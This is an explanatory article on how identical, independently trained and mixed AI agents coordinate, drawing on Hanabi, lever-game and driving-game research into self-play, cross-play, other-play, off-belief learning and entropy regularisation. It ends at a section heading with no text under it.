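# Coordination among identical and independently trained AI agents

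## Identical, independently trained and mixed agents: what is being compared

Two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road, and each must pick a side. They pass safely if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, but collide if one keeps right and the other left. Neither side is better in itself, so a driver who understands the situation perfectly still does not know which to pick. In practice, a convention settles which side to use, and it works only if both drivers follow it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of conventions in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains it, a convention is arbitrary, because another would have served as well, and it sustains itself, because nobody gains by departing from it alone.

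AI agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, may have to work with partners they did not train with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from different firms, which have to handle new traffic situations together every day. Cooperating with an unfamiliar partner on first meeting, without prior joint training or agreement, is called zero-shot coordination. A partner may also be much more familiar, up to an exact copy of the agent itself. Biologists have argued that groups of cells descended from one founder become unified organisms more readily than groups of unrelated cells. The question is whether groups of near-identical AI agents likewise become unified collectives more readily than mixed groups.

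### Matching and role-splitting

The answer depends partly on the task. Driving is a matching task, in which agents succeed by making the same choice. Each cell of the table gives driver A's payoff, then driver B's.

| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dancing as a couple is a role-splitting task because the partners succeed by choosing different actions. One must step forward while the other steps back.

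| | B steps forward | B steps back |
|---|---|---|
| **A steps forward** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A steps back** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

*Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on Lewis's account, calls these correlative and complementary coordination games, and classes the division of labour as complementary. Each table has two good outcomes and no reason to prefer one over the other, so both tasks require a convention.

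Conventions can also determine what a signal means. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, describe them as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. They use the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. Experienced human players sometimes hint at one card to point to another, and a partner who takes the hint literally will miss the message.

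### How training produces a convention

Many of the experiments on this question use reinforcement learning. An agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Herrmann and Abel, 2025) describes the multi-agent version as a search for optimal policies for two or more agents in a shared environment. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each possible next action, given what the agent has observed and done so far.

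Such agents commonly learn through self-play, in which an agent plays with itself or with the partner it trains alongside. Hu and colleagues credit self-play with superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In two-player games like these, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy is safe against any opponent. In cooperative games, however, a strategy that is perfect with one partner may be useless with another.

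The driving game shows how this happens. Let *p* be the probability that a policy picks the right-hand side. In self-play the partner runs the same policy, so picking right succeeds with probability *p* and picking left with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose *p* happens to start at 0.51. Picking right then succeeds slightly more often than picking left, so training raises *p*, which makes right succeed more often still, until the agent always picks right. A run that starts at 0.49 ends with an agent that always picks left. Each agent coordinates perfectly with a copy of itself, but the two crash when they are paired with each other.

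The difference between 0.51 and 0.49 comes from the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. The seed controls different things in different projects. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tunes a language model and uses the seed to set some of the starting weights (the model's adjustable numbers) and the order of the training examples. The data, settings and number of training steps stay the same.

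Researchers measure the result by cross-play, which means testing agents from separate training runs together. The self-play score of a policy is the average total reward, written *J*, that it earns with the partner from its own run. For two runs of a two-player game, the cross-play score is the average over both seatings:

$$\text{cross-play score}=\frac{J(1,2)+J(2,1)}{2}$$

Here *J*(1, 2) is the average total reward when run 1's agent takes the first seat and run 2's agent takes the second, and *J*(2, 1) is the average when they swap seats. Swapping can change the reward because the seats can differ. For instance, in one version of the cooking game Overcooked, only one of the two cooks can see the recipe. If a pair averages 10 points in one seating and 4 in the other, its cross-play score is 7.

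*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) averages these scores over many runs and subtracts average cross-play from average self-play. A large gap indicates that the agents depend on conventions specific to their own run. In the driving game, where half the seeds lead to each side, average self-play is 1 and average cross-play is about ½. Cross-play is lower when there are more options. In the game used in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two players must pick the same card out of five. One run may settle on "always pick green" and another on "always pick purple". If runs are equally likely to settle on each card, separately trained partners match only one time in five.

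A cross-play score can also be poor because one of the partners plays badly. The training seed affects an agent's skill as well as the conventions it learns. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested policies for a low-cost robot arm. Of two models trained on the same demonstrations with different seeds, one succeeded on 6 of 10 trials and the other on none. The second model failed all ten again when retested. To avoid confusing low skill with mismatched conventions, Wolski and colleagues discard versions of a method whose agents score poorly even in self-play before they compare partners.

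### Degrees of likeness

An agent's closest possible partner is a copy, an identical agent that runs the same trained policy or the same model weights. Copies can still behave differently, because they may receive different observations or prompts and may choose their actions partly at random. They also don't automatically know what the other knows. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests a Hanabi policy in self-play by running two instances of it with separate private memories. *Convention for One* gives a human parallel. A woman who takes a pill during the night tips over the medicine bottle so that later, when she may have forgotten, she will know that she took it. She shares every preference with her later self but still needs a convention to tell her later self what she did.

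Copies are also much better suited to tasks that require them to choose alike than to tasks that require them to choose differently. Suppose two copies see the same thing and each independently picks the first of two options with probability *p*. They choose alike with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which reaches 1 when the policy always makes the same choice. The probability that they choose differently is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most ½. To split roles reliably, they need something that distinguishes them, such as a seat number, a message or a different view of the scene.

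The next degree is an independently trained agent that differs only in its random seed. Most research on zero-shot coordination tests this case, partly because one team can do so by running one program several times. Agents from different teams would differ in more than the seed, since even teams that start from the same published method will write different code and may choose different neural network architectures. Wolski and colleagues tested how much such differences matter in Yokai, a cooperative card game. They trained 176 policies across 22 versions of one method and kept the 11 versions that played competently. The average cross-play score was 4.89 between seeds of the same version and 4.85 between versions, so changing the implementation barely lowered the score. The result covers one game and one training method, Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues designed to discourage arbitrary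 conventions, so it may not apply to agents trained by ordinary self-play.

Partners trained by a different method are a harder test. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that cross-play between seeds alone is not rigorous enough, and adds 40 partners trained with four self-play methods that were not designed for coordination with unfamiliar partners. Chirra and colleagues treat success between seeds as necessary but not sufficient. If agents from separate runs of the same method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with agents trained by other methods.

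A language model's partner may come from another company. The two models then have separate weights and developers, but they are only partly independent because they learned from much of the same text. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, reviewed published descriptions of well-known models and found substantial overlap in their training data. GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi models all drew on Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to October 2023 trained on it. Developers have disclosed much less since then, so nobody outside the companies can measure the overlap between current models. Vu and colleagues add that models may also grow more alike by training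 on text that other models wrote, since the web now holds a great deal of it.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on open-ended questions and found that different families often gave very similar answers, sometimes with whole phrases in common. Shared training text is a plausible reason. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found closely related forecasting errors in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests that similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture may also contribute.

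A common background may help agents coordinate. Hu and colleagues contrast their setting with the puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. People can often solve it because certain places stand out to both of them. No option stands out to an agent that knows its options only as interchangeable levers, but the same places might stand out to two language models that have read about the same city.

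The last kind of partner is a person, who brings conventions from outside the training run. Some of these conventions are explicit. Fukushima and Puphal note that a community of Hanabi players publishes and teaches its own system of hints. An agent can play excellently with its copies, and well with agents trained from other seeds, without having learned any of that system.

### What likeness may supply or remove

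How similar agents are can affect whether they share conventions, whether they share interests, and how much abilities and errors vary within the group. These effects are separate, and an experiment on one provides little evidence about the others.

In the driving and card games, both players receive the same reward, so neither has a reason to work against the other. When they fail, it is because they chose incompatible conventions.

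Interests matter when partners rank the good outcomes differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dropped phone call. If one person calls back and the other waits, they talk, but the caller pays for the call, so the caller's payoff is 1 and the other's is 2. If both call or both wait, each gets 0. A rule about who calls back would solve the coordination problem, but each person would prefer the rule that makes the other call. Agents running the same weights can still have this kind of conflict. If one copy of a language model is told to bargain for a buyer and another for a seller, they share everything they learned in training but bargain for different prices.

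Similarity in abilities and errors can be harmful. If three agents each answer 80% of questions correctly and decide by majority vote, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent, when they always make the same mistakes. Real models fall between these two cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more closely correlated between models from the same company or with the same base architecture.

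### The claim from biology

*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) argues that multicellular organisms began when daughter cells stayed attached to a single founder cell, and that these groups initially had no internal conflict because their cells were genetically identical. Insect colonies with a worker caste grew from families with one mother and one father. Their members were closely related but not identical, so their interests were less completely aligned, and Bourke thinks some conflicts, such as who replaces the founding queen, were there from the beginning. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) reports that organisms whose cells can reproduce only as part of the group have evolved only where the group forms by cell division, never where free-living cells gather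 together. The general claim is that groups from one founder cell or one family have less internal conflict and so unify more readily.

The corresponding property in AI is integration, the degree to which the members of a group act as one agent, with shared conventions, little conflict of interest and a working division of labour. The claim would gain support if groups of copies did better than equally skilled mixed groups on all three counts, including on tasks where a member could gain at the others' expense and tasks that require different roles. It would lose support if separately trained agents did as well once they had a common method or could communicate, if copies with different instructions competed as hard as separately trained agents, or if copies kept duplicating one another's work and mistakes.

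A high self-play score is weak evidence about whether being alike helps agents coordinate, because self-play partners are usually alike and have also developed together. In the Overcooked experiments of Chirra and colleagues, the same process develops two policies as a pair, each written for one cook's role, so the cooks can work well together without being copies. A fair test of whether likeness helps has to compare copies with partners like these, as well as with agents that developed separately.

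## Hanabi: agents that play well with themselves and fail with one another

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark for AI because the players can communicate very little and have to work out why a partner acted as they did. Because the players share a single score, researchers can also study conventions separately from conflicts of interest.

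### The rules, and why hints are scarce

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it places, so the maximum is 25. Players can see every hand except their own. In the two-player version, which most of the experiments below use, each player holds five cards.

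On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. If a played card comes next in its colour, it goes onto that colour's stack. Otherwise the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

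Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose the red stack is empty and a partner points out a single red card in your hand. You don't know that it is a 1, but the partner would have had little reason to mention it otherwise, so you play it.

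Fukushima and Puphal measured how much agents rely on such inferences by comparing how often plays failed with how often they would be expected to fail if the player knew only what the rules guarantee. They used agents trained by off-belief learning, a later method that builds up conventions in stages. At the most advanced stage, cards that an agent played straight after a colour hint failed 0.8% of the time, compared with an expected 41.1%. In effect, both partners had adopted the rule that a colour hint marks a card as safe to play.

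### How a hint acquires a private meaning

Self-play can produce rules that nobody would guess. Suppose that early in a training run, an agent hints "blue" slightly more often when its partner's first card is useless. A partner that discards its first card after a blue hint then scores slightly better, so training strengthens that response. Once the response is dependable, hinting "blue" becomes a good way to get rid of a useless first card, so training strengthens that habit too. Blue has no natural connection with discarding a first card, and a run with different chance events early in training will give the same hint another meaning.

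Hu and colleagues found a pair of agents with this problem. They recorded what each agent did after each kind of hint over 1,000 self-play games. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from a different run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". When the two play together and the first agent hints for its partner to discard a useless card, the partner plays a different card instead, which may well lose them a life. The game ends when they have lost three lives.

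Bard and colleagues had already seen the same failure with a different training method, ACHA. They took the ten best agents from 50 independent two-player runs and tested every pairing over 1,000 games. Each agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. Scores dropped sharply when agents from different runs played together, and some agents scored almost nothing with any of the others. Bard and colleagues scored a game as zero if the team lost all its lives, even if it had played many cards correctly.

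Scores drop because the agents have learned different habits. In one run, a hint of any colour led the partner to discard its fourth card about 40% of the time, compared with about 10% of turns overall. In another run, the colour of the hint indicated which card the partner should play. Bard and colleagues also tested four-player teams of one agent and three copies of another, and those teams' scores fell dramatically too.

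Separate self-play runs sometimes arrive at the same conventions. Bard and colleagues also trained agents with a method called Rainbow, and these learned nearly the same strategy in every run. They mostly gave rank hints, typically to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. The researchers suspect the runs were so similar because Rainbow agents remembered only the last action, which limited the possible strategies, and because early failures left every run at effectively the same starting point. Rainbow agents still scored poorly when paired with ACHA agents.

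*A Cooperative Benchmark*, a blog post announcing the Hanabi challenge, observes that people joining a new group usually adjust by taking fewer risks, and may avoid elaborate signals until a teammate uses one. The best agents of the time could not adjust this way because their conventions were "both intricate and quite rigid".

### The lever game

Playing simply with a stranger is safer but somewhat less efficient. Hu and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers without communicating. They receive 1 if they pick the same lever and nothing otherwise. No lever stands out, so they can only pick at random, which gives them a one in ten chance of matching and an expected reward of 0.1.

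Now suppose that one of the levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. Strangers who choose at random among the other nine match one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. Both players can identify the odd lever without any agreement, so they can both choose it and get 0.9. The odd lever would be the better choice for strangers even if its reward were only 0.2.

Self-play leads to a different answer because partners who train together can settle on any lever and match every time. Matching on one of the nine ordinary levers earns 1, while matching on the odd lever earns 0.9. A method that maximises the self-play score will therefore choose an ordinary lever, and which one depends on the run. Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 seeds. The self-play agents earned the full reward in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

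*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar choice for two robots on a collision course, which can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Swerving raises the same problem as picking a side of the unmarked road. Slowing down is like pulling the odd lever, because it does not require the robots to agree on a side.

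### Other-play

Other-play, Hu and colleagues' own training method, does find the odd lever. Write π¹ and π² for the policies of the first and second player, and *J* for their average total reward. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises

$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$$

Other-play looks for the pair that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. The method draws a relabelling φ uniformly at random from Φ, and φ(π²) is the second player's policy after that relabelling. For instance, if π² always pulls lever 3, φ(π²) might always pull lever 7. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over these draws.

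In the lever game, a relabelling can shuffle the nine ordinary levers but can't swap any of them with the odd lever, because that would change the payoffs. An agent that always pulls the same ordinary lever therefore matches its relabelled partner only one time in nine and averages 0.11, while one that pulls the odd lever matches every time and averages 0.9. Training now favours the odd lever as a result. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, other-play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with partners from separate runs.

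In Hanabi, this training method gives each agent its own random rearrangement of the five colours at the start of every game. There are 120 possible rearrangements, so one agent's blue may be the other's red. If an agent hints "blue" to mean "discard your first card", its partner sees a different colour from one game to the next and cannot learn to connect blue with discarding. The code earns no reward, and training favours signals that the rearrangement doesn't change, such as rank hints.

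Other-play cannot help when nothing in the game distinguishes the good options. On the unmarked road, left and right are symmetric, so every policy succeeds half the time under the other-play objective. Drivers trained this way would still need a convention from another source.

Other-play also needs the symmetries as input. Hu and colleagues supplied the colour rearrangements themselves, which was easy because the rules of Hanabi treat all colours alike. Lucas and Allen (2022) argue in *Any-Play* that this requirement makes other-play impractical in complex settings, where the symmetries are hard to work out in advance. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) use a method that learns suitable relabellings instead.

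Even with the right symmetries, separate runs of other-play can disagree. Hu and colleagues gave an informal proof that other-play is the best method for two designers to agree on, but Treutlein and colleagues showed that the proof assumes a single best policy. In their counterexample, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 in each round if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's choice after the first round. The levers are symmetric, so the players have to start at random. If they match, they can match again either by both repeating their choice or by both switching.

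Both plans are optimal under other-play. Two repeaters, or two switchers, have an expected total of ½, because they break even on average in the first round, and half the time they match and go on to gain 1 in the second. A repeater paired with a switcher has an expected total of −½, because whenever they match in the first round, they always miss in the second. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, separate other-play runs learned the two plans about equally often.

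They repaired the method by adding a fixed rule for choosing between equally good policies. They were not satisfied with this solution, because everyone must adopt the arbitrary rule beforehand, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without such agreements.

### The 2020 cross-play results

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in two-player Hanabi. Their base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for the game. They also tried an auxiliary task, in which the agent learns to predict whether each card in its own hand is playable, discardable or unknown. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods and tested each pairing of agents trained with the same method over 10,000 games.

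| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods scored about 24 in self-play, so weak play cannot explain the low cross-play scores. The base agents were excellent players that had learned incompatible conventions. With both additions, agents from separate runs came within two points of their self-play score, so agents do not have to be copies to coordinate well. Later methods have almost completely closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

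In Hanabi, other-play lowered the base agents' score in the self-play column by only 0.04 points, so they could give up their private colour codes and still play almost exactly as well with their own partners. In the lever game, by contrast, the safe choice reduces the reward by a tenth.

The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores more than other-play did, even though it does not change the colours, so colour codes were not the only problem. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what hints literally reveal and on predictions they are confident about. When they excluded the worst agent from each group, the auxiliary task alone averaged 21.09 and the combination with other-play averaged 22.49, so much of the apparent benefit of adding other-play came from a single badly matched agent.

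Hu and colleagues trained the 12 agents in each group using four neural network architectures, with three seeds for each. The networks had either one or two layers before the part that keeps track of earlier turns, and some had a connection that bypassed that part. Among agents trained with other-play alone, those with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with one another. With more complicated networks, agents developed different strategies and cross-play scores fell.

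A likely reason is that a more capable network can learn more elaborate conventions, including some that other-play does not remove. The least compatible partner of the best agent trained with other-play alone used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so rearranging the colours does not change it. Architecture does not always matter this much, since the Yokai versions that Wolski and colleagues found compatible also differed in network type and depth.

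Hu and colleagues also trained two separate populations of four agents, in which each agent practised with all the members of its own population. Agents scored about 23.5 within their population and about 20 with members of the other. They did this well across populations mostly because they seldom gave colour hints, which the two populations used in very different ways. These agents also varied less in their settings than the 12 in each main group, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the main groups.

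### The test with 20 people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, without being told anything about either. To reduce the effect of lucky deals, the researchers used every deck twice, with a different person and a different agent each time. They also alternated which agent people played with first.

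The other-play agent averaged 15.75 points with people, and the self-play agent averaged 9.15. In 20 comparisons, each using the same deck for both agents, the other-play agent did better in 15, tied in 2 and did worse in 3. Teams with the other-play agent lost all their lives in 45% of games, and teams with the self-play agent did so in 85%.

In this test, teams kept the points they had scored before losing their last life. Under the published rules, those games would have scored zero, so only three of the self-play agent's 20 games would have earned any points. Its average would have been at most 3.75, and the other-play agent's at most 13.75.

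The test was small, with one agent of each kind, and it did not isolate the effect of other-play. The other-play agent was the best of a newly trained group that also used the auxiliary task, while the self-play agent came from an earlier public release. The self-play agent was strong for its kind, averaging 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed, but it still did badly with people. This suggests that success between seeds is a poor guide to success with humans.

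The other-play agent also scored about six points lower with people than its group averaged in cross-play. That score was close to the average of around 15 that Hu and colleagues cite for an earlier agent hand-coded to play with humans.

### Partners trained by other methods

Lucas and Allen object that cross-play between agents made by the same method is too easy a test. In the lever game, for example, an other-play agent pulls the odd lever, which is the right choice if its partner was trained the same way. But a self-play partner pulls one of the ordinary levers, so the pair earns nothing. A second self-play agent would do better with that partner, matching its choice one time in nine.

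*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) defines a strategy's vulnerability as its score in training minus the lowest score it could get with new partners from a specified set. Pulling the odd lever has a vulnerability of 0 if the set contains only other-play agents, but 0.9 if it includes self-play agents. Other-play therefore protects an agent only if its partners use a compatible method.

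To see how much this matters in Hanabi, Lucas and Allen collected 128 agents trained by nine methods and had every pair play 2,500 games. They included their own method, Any-Play, which trains two players. In each game, the first player receives a random number and earns extra reward if the second can infer the number from how the first plays. This pushes the first player to develop many distinct styles. The second learns to adapt to all of them, and only the second takes part in the final tests.

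The table gives average scores for four of the methods. The last column gives scores with partners from three methods that were not designed for playing with strangers.

| Method | Same-method partners | Partners from all other methods | Partners not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task and other-play | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
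| SAD with the auxiliary task and Any-Play | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Adding other-play to the auxiliary task raised the score with same-method partners by more than four points but did not improve the score with other partners. The contrast was clearest for off-belief learning, whose agents played as well with partners from separate runs as with themselves but scored only 5.2 with agents made by other methods. Lucas and Allen attribute this to separate runs of the method converging on a single policy, which agents trained differently are unlikely to share. Any-Play scored highest with agents made by other methods, though its lead was modest and its self-play score was lower, at 22.5.

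Whether the objection counts against other-play depends on what its users can agree on. Wolski and colleagues point out that zero-shot coordination, as Treutlein and colleagues formalised it, assumes that the parties have chosen a method together, which sidesteps the problem. Car makers could choose one through a common standard, but an agent that has to work with whatever other agents it meets could not rely on such an agreement.

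Lucas and Allen acknowledge that the scores with other methods also depend on which agents are in the pool. Of the 104 agents they obtained from earlier projects, 92 were built on the same underlying algorithm. Scores might be lower with a more varied pool.

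## Training that makes separate runs compatible, and its limits with human partners

Other-play can prevent private codes only if its designers know a game's symmetries in advance. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a simpler way to make separate runs compatible. They trained agents by ordinary self-play but turned up a standard setting that rewards agents for making more random choices. In Hanabi, these agents scored almost as well with an agent from another run as with a copy of themselves. Tests so far suggest that such agents often don't play well with people.

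### How random choices remove arbitrary conventions

Forkel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. Both players receive the payoff shown in the table.

| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pick 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Pick 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Pick 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Partners who train together can score the maximum of 2 by both picking action 1 or both picking action 2. These two solutions are symmetric, so some runs will settle on one and some on the other. Agents from runs that settled on different actions score −2 when paired. If half the runs settle on each action, the average score over many pairings is 0. Action 3 gives 1 whatever the partner does, so separately trained agents would do better if they all chose it.

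Ordinary self-play misses action 3 because, as in the driving game, training amplifies any small early preference for action 1 or action 2.

Entropy regularisation pushes in the opposite direction. Entropy measures how random a choice is. If an agent picks its available actions with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

It is 0 when the agent always picks the same action, and highest when every action is equally likely. In a one-round game like this one, regularised training looks for the policies that maximise

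$$J+\alpha H$$

where *J* is the average reward, *H* is the two players' combined entropy, and α is the entropy coefficient, which the researcher chooses. When α is small, there are still two separate best solutions. When it is large enough, there is only one. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with six coefficients from 0.4 to 1.4, using five seeds for each. Somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2, the runs stopped splitting between actions 1 and 2 and became fully compatible.

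Agents trained this way still choose quite randomly. The probability of each action *a* is proportional to

$$e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the average reward for that action against the partner's current policy. With α at 1.2, each agent picks action 3 about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28% of the time, so a pair averages only about 0.69. But action 3 is now the most likely choice. Against a partner who picks actions 1 and 2 equally often, the gains and losses from picking either of them cancel out.

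Forkel and colleagues therefore add a step after training, which they call greedification, that makes each agent always take the action to which its trained policy assigns the highest probability. In this game, both players then pick action 3 and score 1.

### The theorem

Forkel and colleagues proved a similar result for any cooperative game of the kind they study, including games with many rounds and hidden information. Each game has a finite threshold for α above which training leads to the same policies from every starting point, and these policies respect all of the game's symmetries. They must respect the symmetries because training has only one endpoint. If it could end in a policy that favoured action 1, it could equally end in the relabelled policy that favoured action 2, and there would be two endpoints.

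The proof assumes that the agent has a separate adjustable number for every action in every situation, and that training follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. In practice, researchers use neural networks, which use the same numbers across many situations, and take larger steps based on noisy estimates. An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to noisy steps of ordinary size, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew the extension after finding a mistake in its proof. They still think the extension is true.

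The theorem also depends on how the bonus works in games with several rounds. Standard training rewards randomness in an agent's current choice. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also rewards earlier actions that lead to situations where the agent can be random later. Suppose scoring 2 in the three-action game opened an extra round with ten options, all worth nothing. Under maximum-entropy learning, agents would have an added reason to agree on action 1 or action 2 so they could reach that round, and raising α would make the problem worse.

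The theorem also does not guarantee that the shared policy will perform well. As α grows, the reward matters less, and agents eventually choose almost completely at random.

### Results in Hanabi

In Hanabi, the shared policy was excellent. Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and varied the entropy coefficient. They trained five agents for the five-player game and four for each of the other player counts. In cross-play, every member of a team came from a different run.

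| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, higher entropy raised the cross-play score by nine points and lowered the self-play score by only 0.03. The cross-play gain was larger in bigger teams. At low entropy, four agents from different runs scored almost nothing together, probably because one player who misreads the others' hints can use up the team's lives. At high entropy, they scored 24.10, within a quarter of a point of the score of a team of copies.

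The remaining two-point gap in the five-player game depended partly on the neural network's design. Five-player agents with a network that processes public and private information separately scored 23.73 in self-play and 23.59 in cross-play.

Agents without memory, which could see only their latest observation, needed a much higher entropy coefficient before separate runs became compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that these agents had to rely on very specialised conventions to convey enough information. In the original Hanabi experiments, however, researchers suspected that a short memory had made separate runs more alike, so limiting memory does not have a consistent effect.

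Researchers may have overlooked this method because they rarely tried such high coefficients. Forkel and colleagues knew of no earlier Overcooked study that used a coefficient above 0.1, but they found that cross-play in the game could keep improving as the coefficient rose to 0.5.

### When randomness prevents coordination

Some good plans work only if a partner is reliable. In another game from Forkel and colleagues, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair a reward of 10, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal, give up 3 to show Bob the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can also end the game for the same reward instead of guessing.

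Self-play agents use the light as a code, which carries no penalty. They score 10 points with their own partners, but −10 with partners for whom "on" means the other animal. Agents that haven't trained together do best if Alice shows Bob the animal, which earns 7 points, and agents learned to do this when the entropy coefficient was high enough. When the penalty for showing the animal was raised to 8 points, this was still the best plan for strangers, though it earned only 2. But at the entropy level needed to stop agents from inventing codes, Bob guessed too randomly for Alice to risk the penalty, so she ended the game for 1 point.

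Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, found a similar problem in Yōkai, where players have to group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then reveals or places a hint card. Players can end the game early for a much higher score, but they lose if the cards are not yet grouped. To do well, they need to be confident about what their partner's moves and hints mean.

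In the simplest version, with two players and nine cards, ordinary self-play agents scored 7.5 with their own partners and 1.6 in cross-play. High-entropy agents also scored 7.5 in self-play, but only 4.1 in cross-play. When Forkel and colleagues raised the entropy coefficient enough to close this gap, the agents could no longer learn to play effectively. In an extreme case with three players, Ruhdorfer and colleagues' high-entropy agents scored 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play because they had learned to end the game immediately.

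Other-play did better in two-player Yokai, with a cross-play score of 4.8, although high-entropy training beats it in Hanabi. Five people who played 25 games averaged 5.7, even though they had to remember the cards they had seen and the agents did not. A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is therefore useful only if both are high, and a method that achieves this in one game may not in another.

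### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced an earlier method that makes separate runs agree by controlling how agents interpret one another. In off-belief learning, an agent learns to act as though its partner's past moves came from a fixed base policy, while expecting both players to play well from now on. At level 1, the base policy is completely random. If a partner points out a green card, the agent learns that the card is green but draws no conclusion about why the partner mentioned it, since a random player could have given any hint. This prevents private codes from forming. Each higher level uses the policy from the level below as its base, so at level 2 the agent can assume that its partner had sensible reasons. For example, if the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner probably knows a reason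 not to make it.

Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given base policy, this procedure has only one solution in games where players take turns. When players move simultaneously, as in the driving game, separate runs can still settle on different conventions. In two-player Hanabi, level 1 agents, which don't interpret hints beyond their literal meaning, scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. Level 4 agents scored 24.10 and 23.76.

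High-entropy training matches or slightly exceeds these results in much less computing time. On the same type of chip, Forkel and colleagues needed a little over 40 hours for a two-player run of their method and more than 240 hours for six levels of off-belief learning.

### Bots that play Hanabi like people

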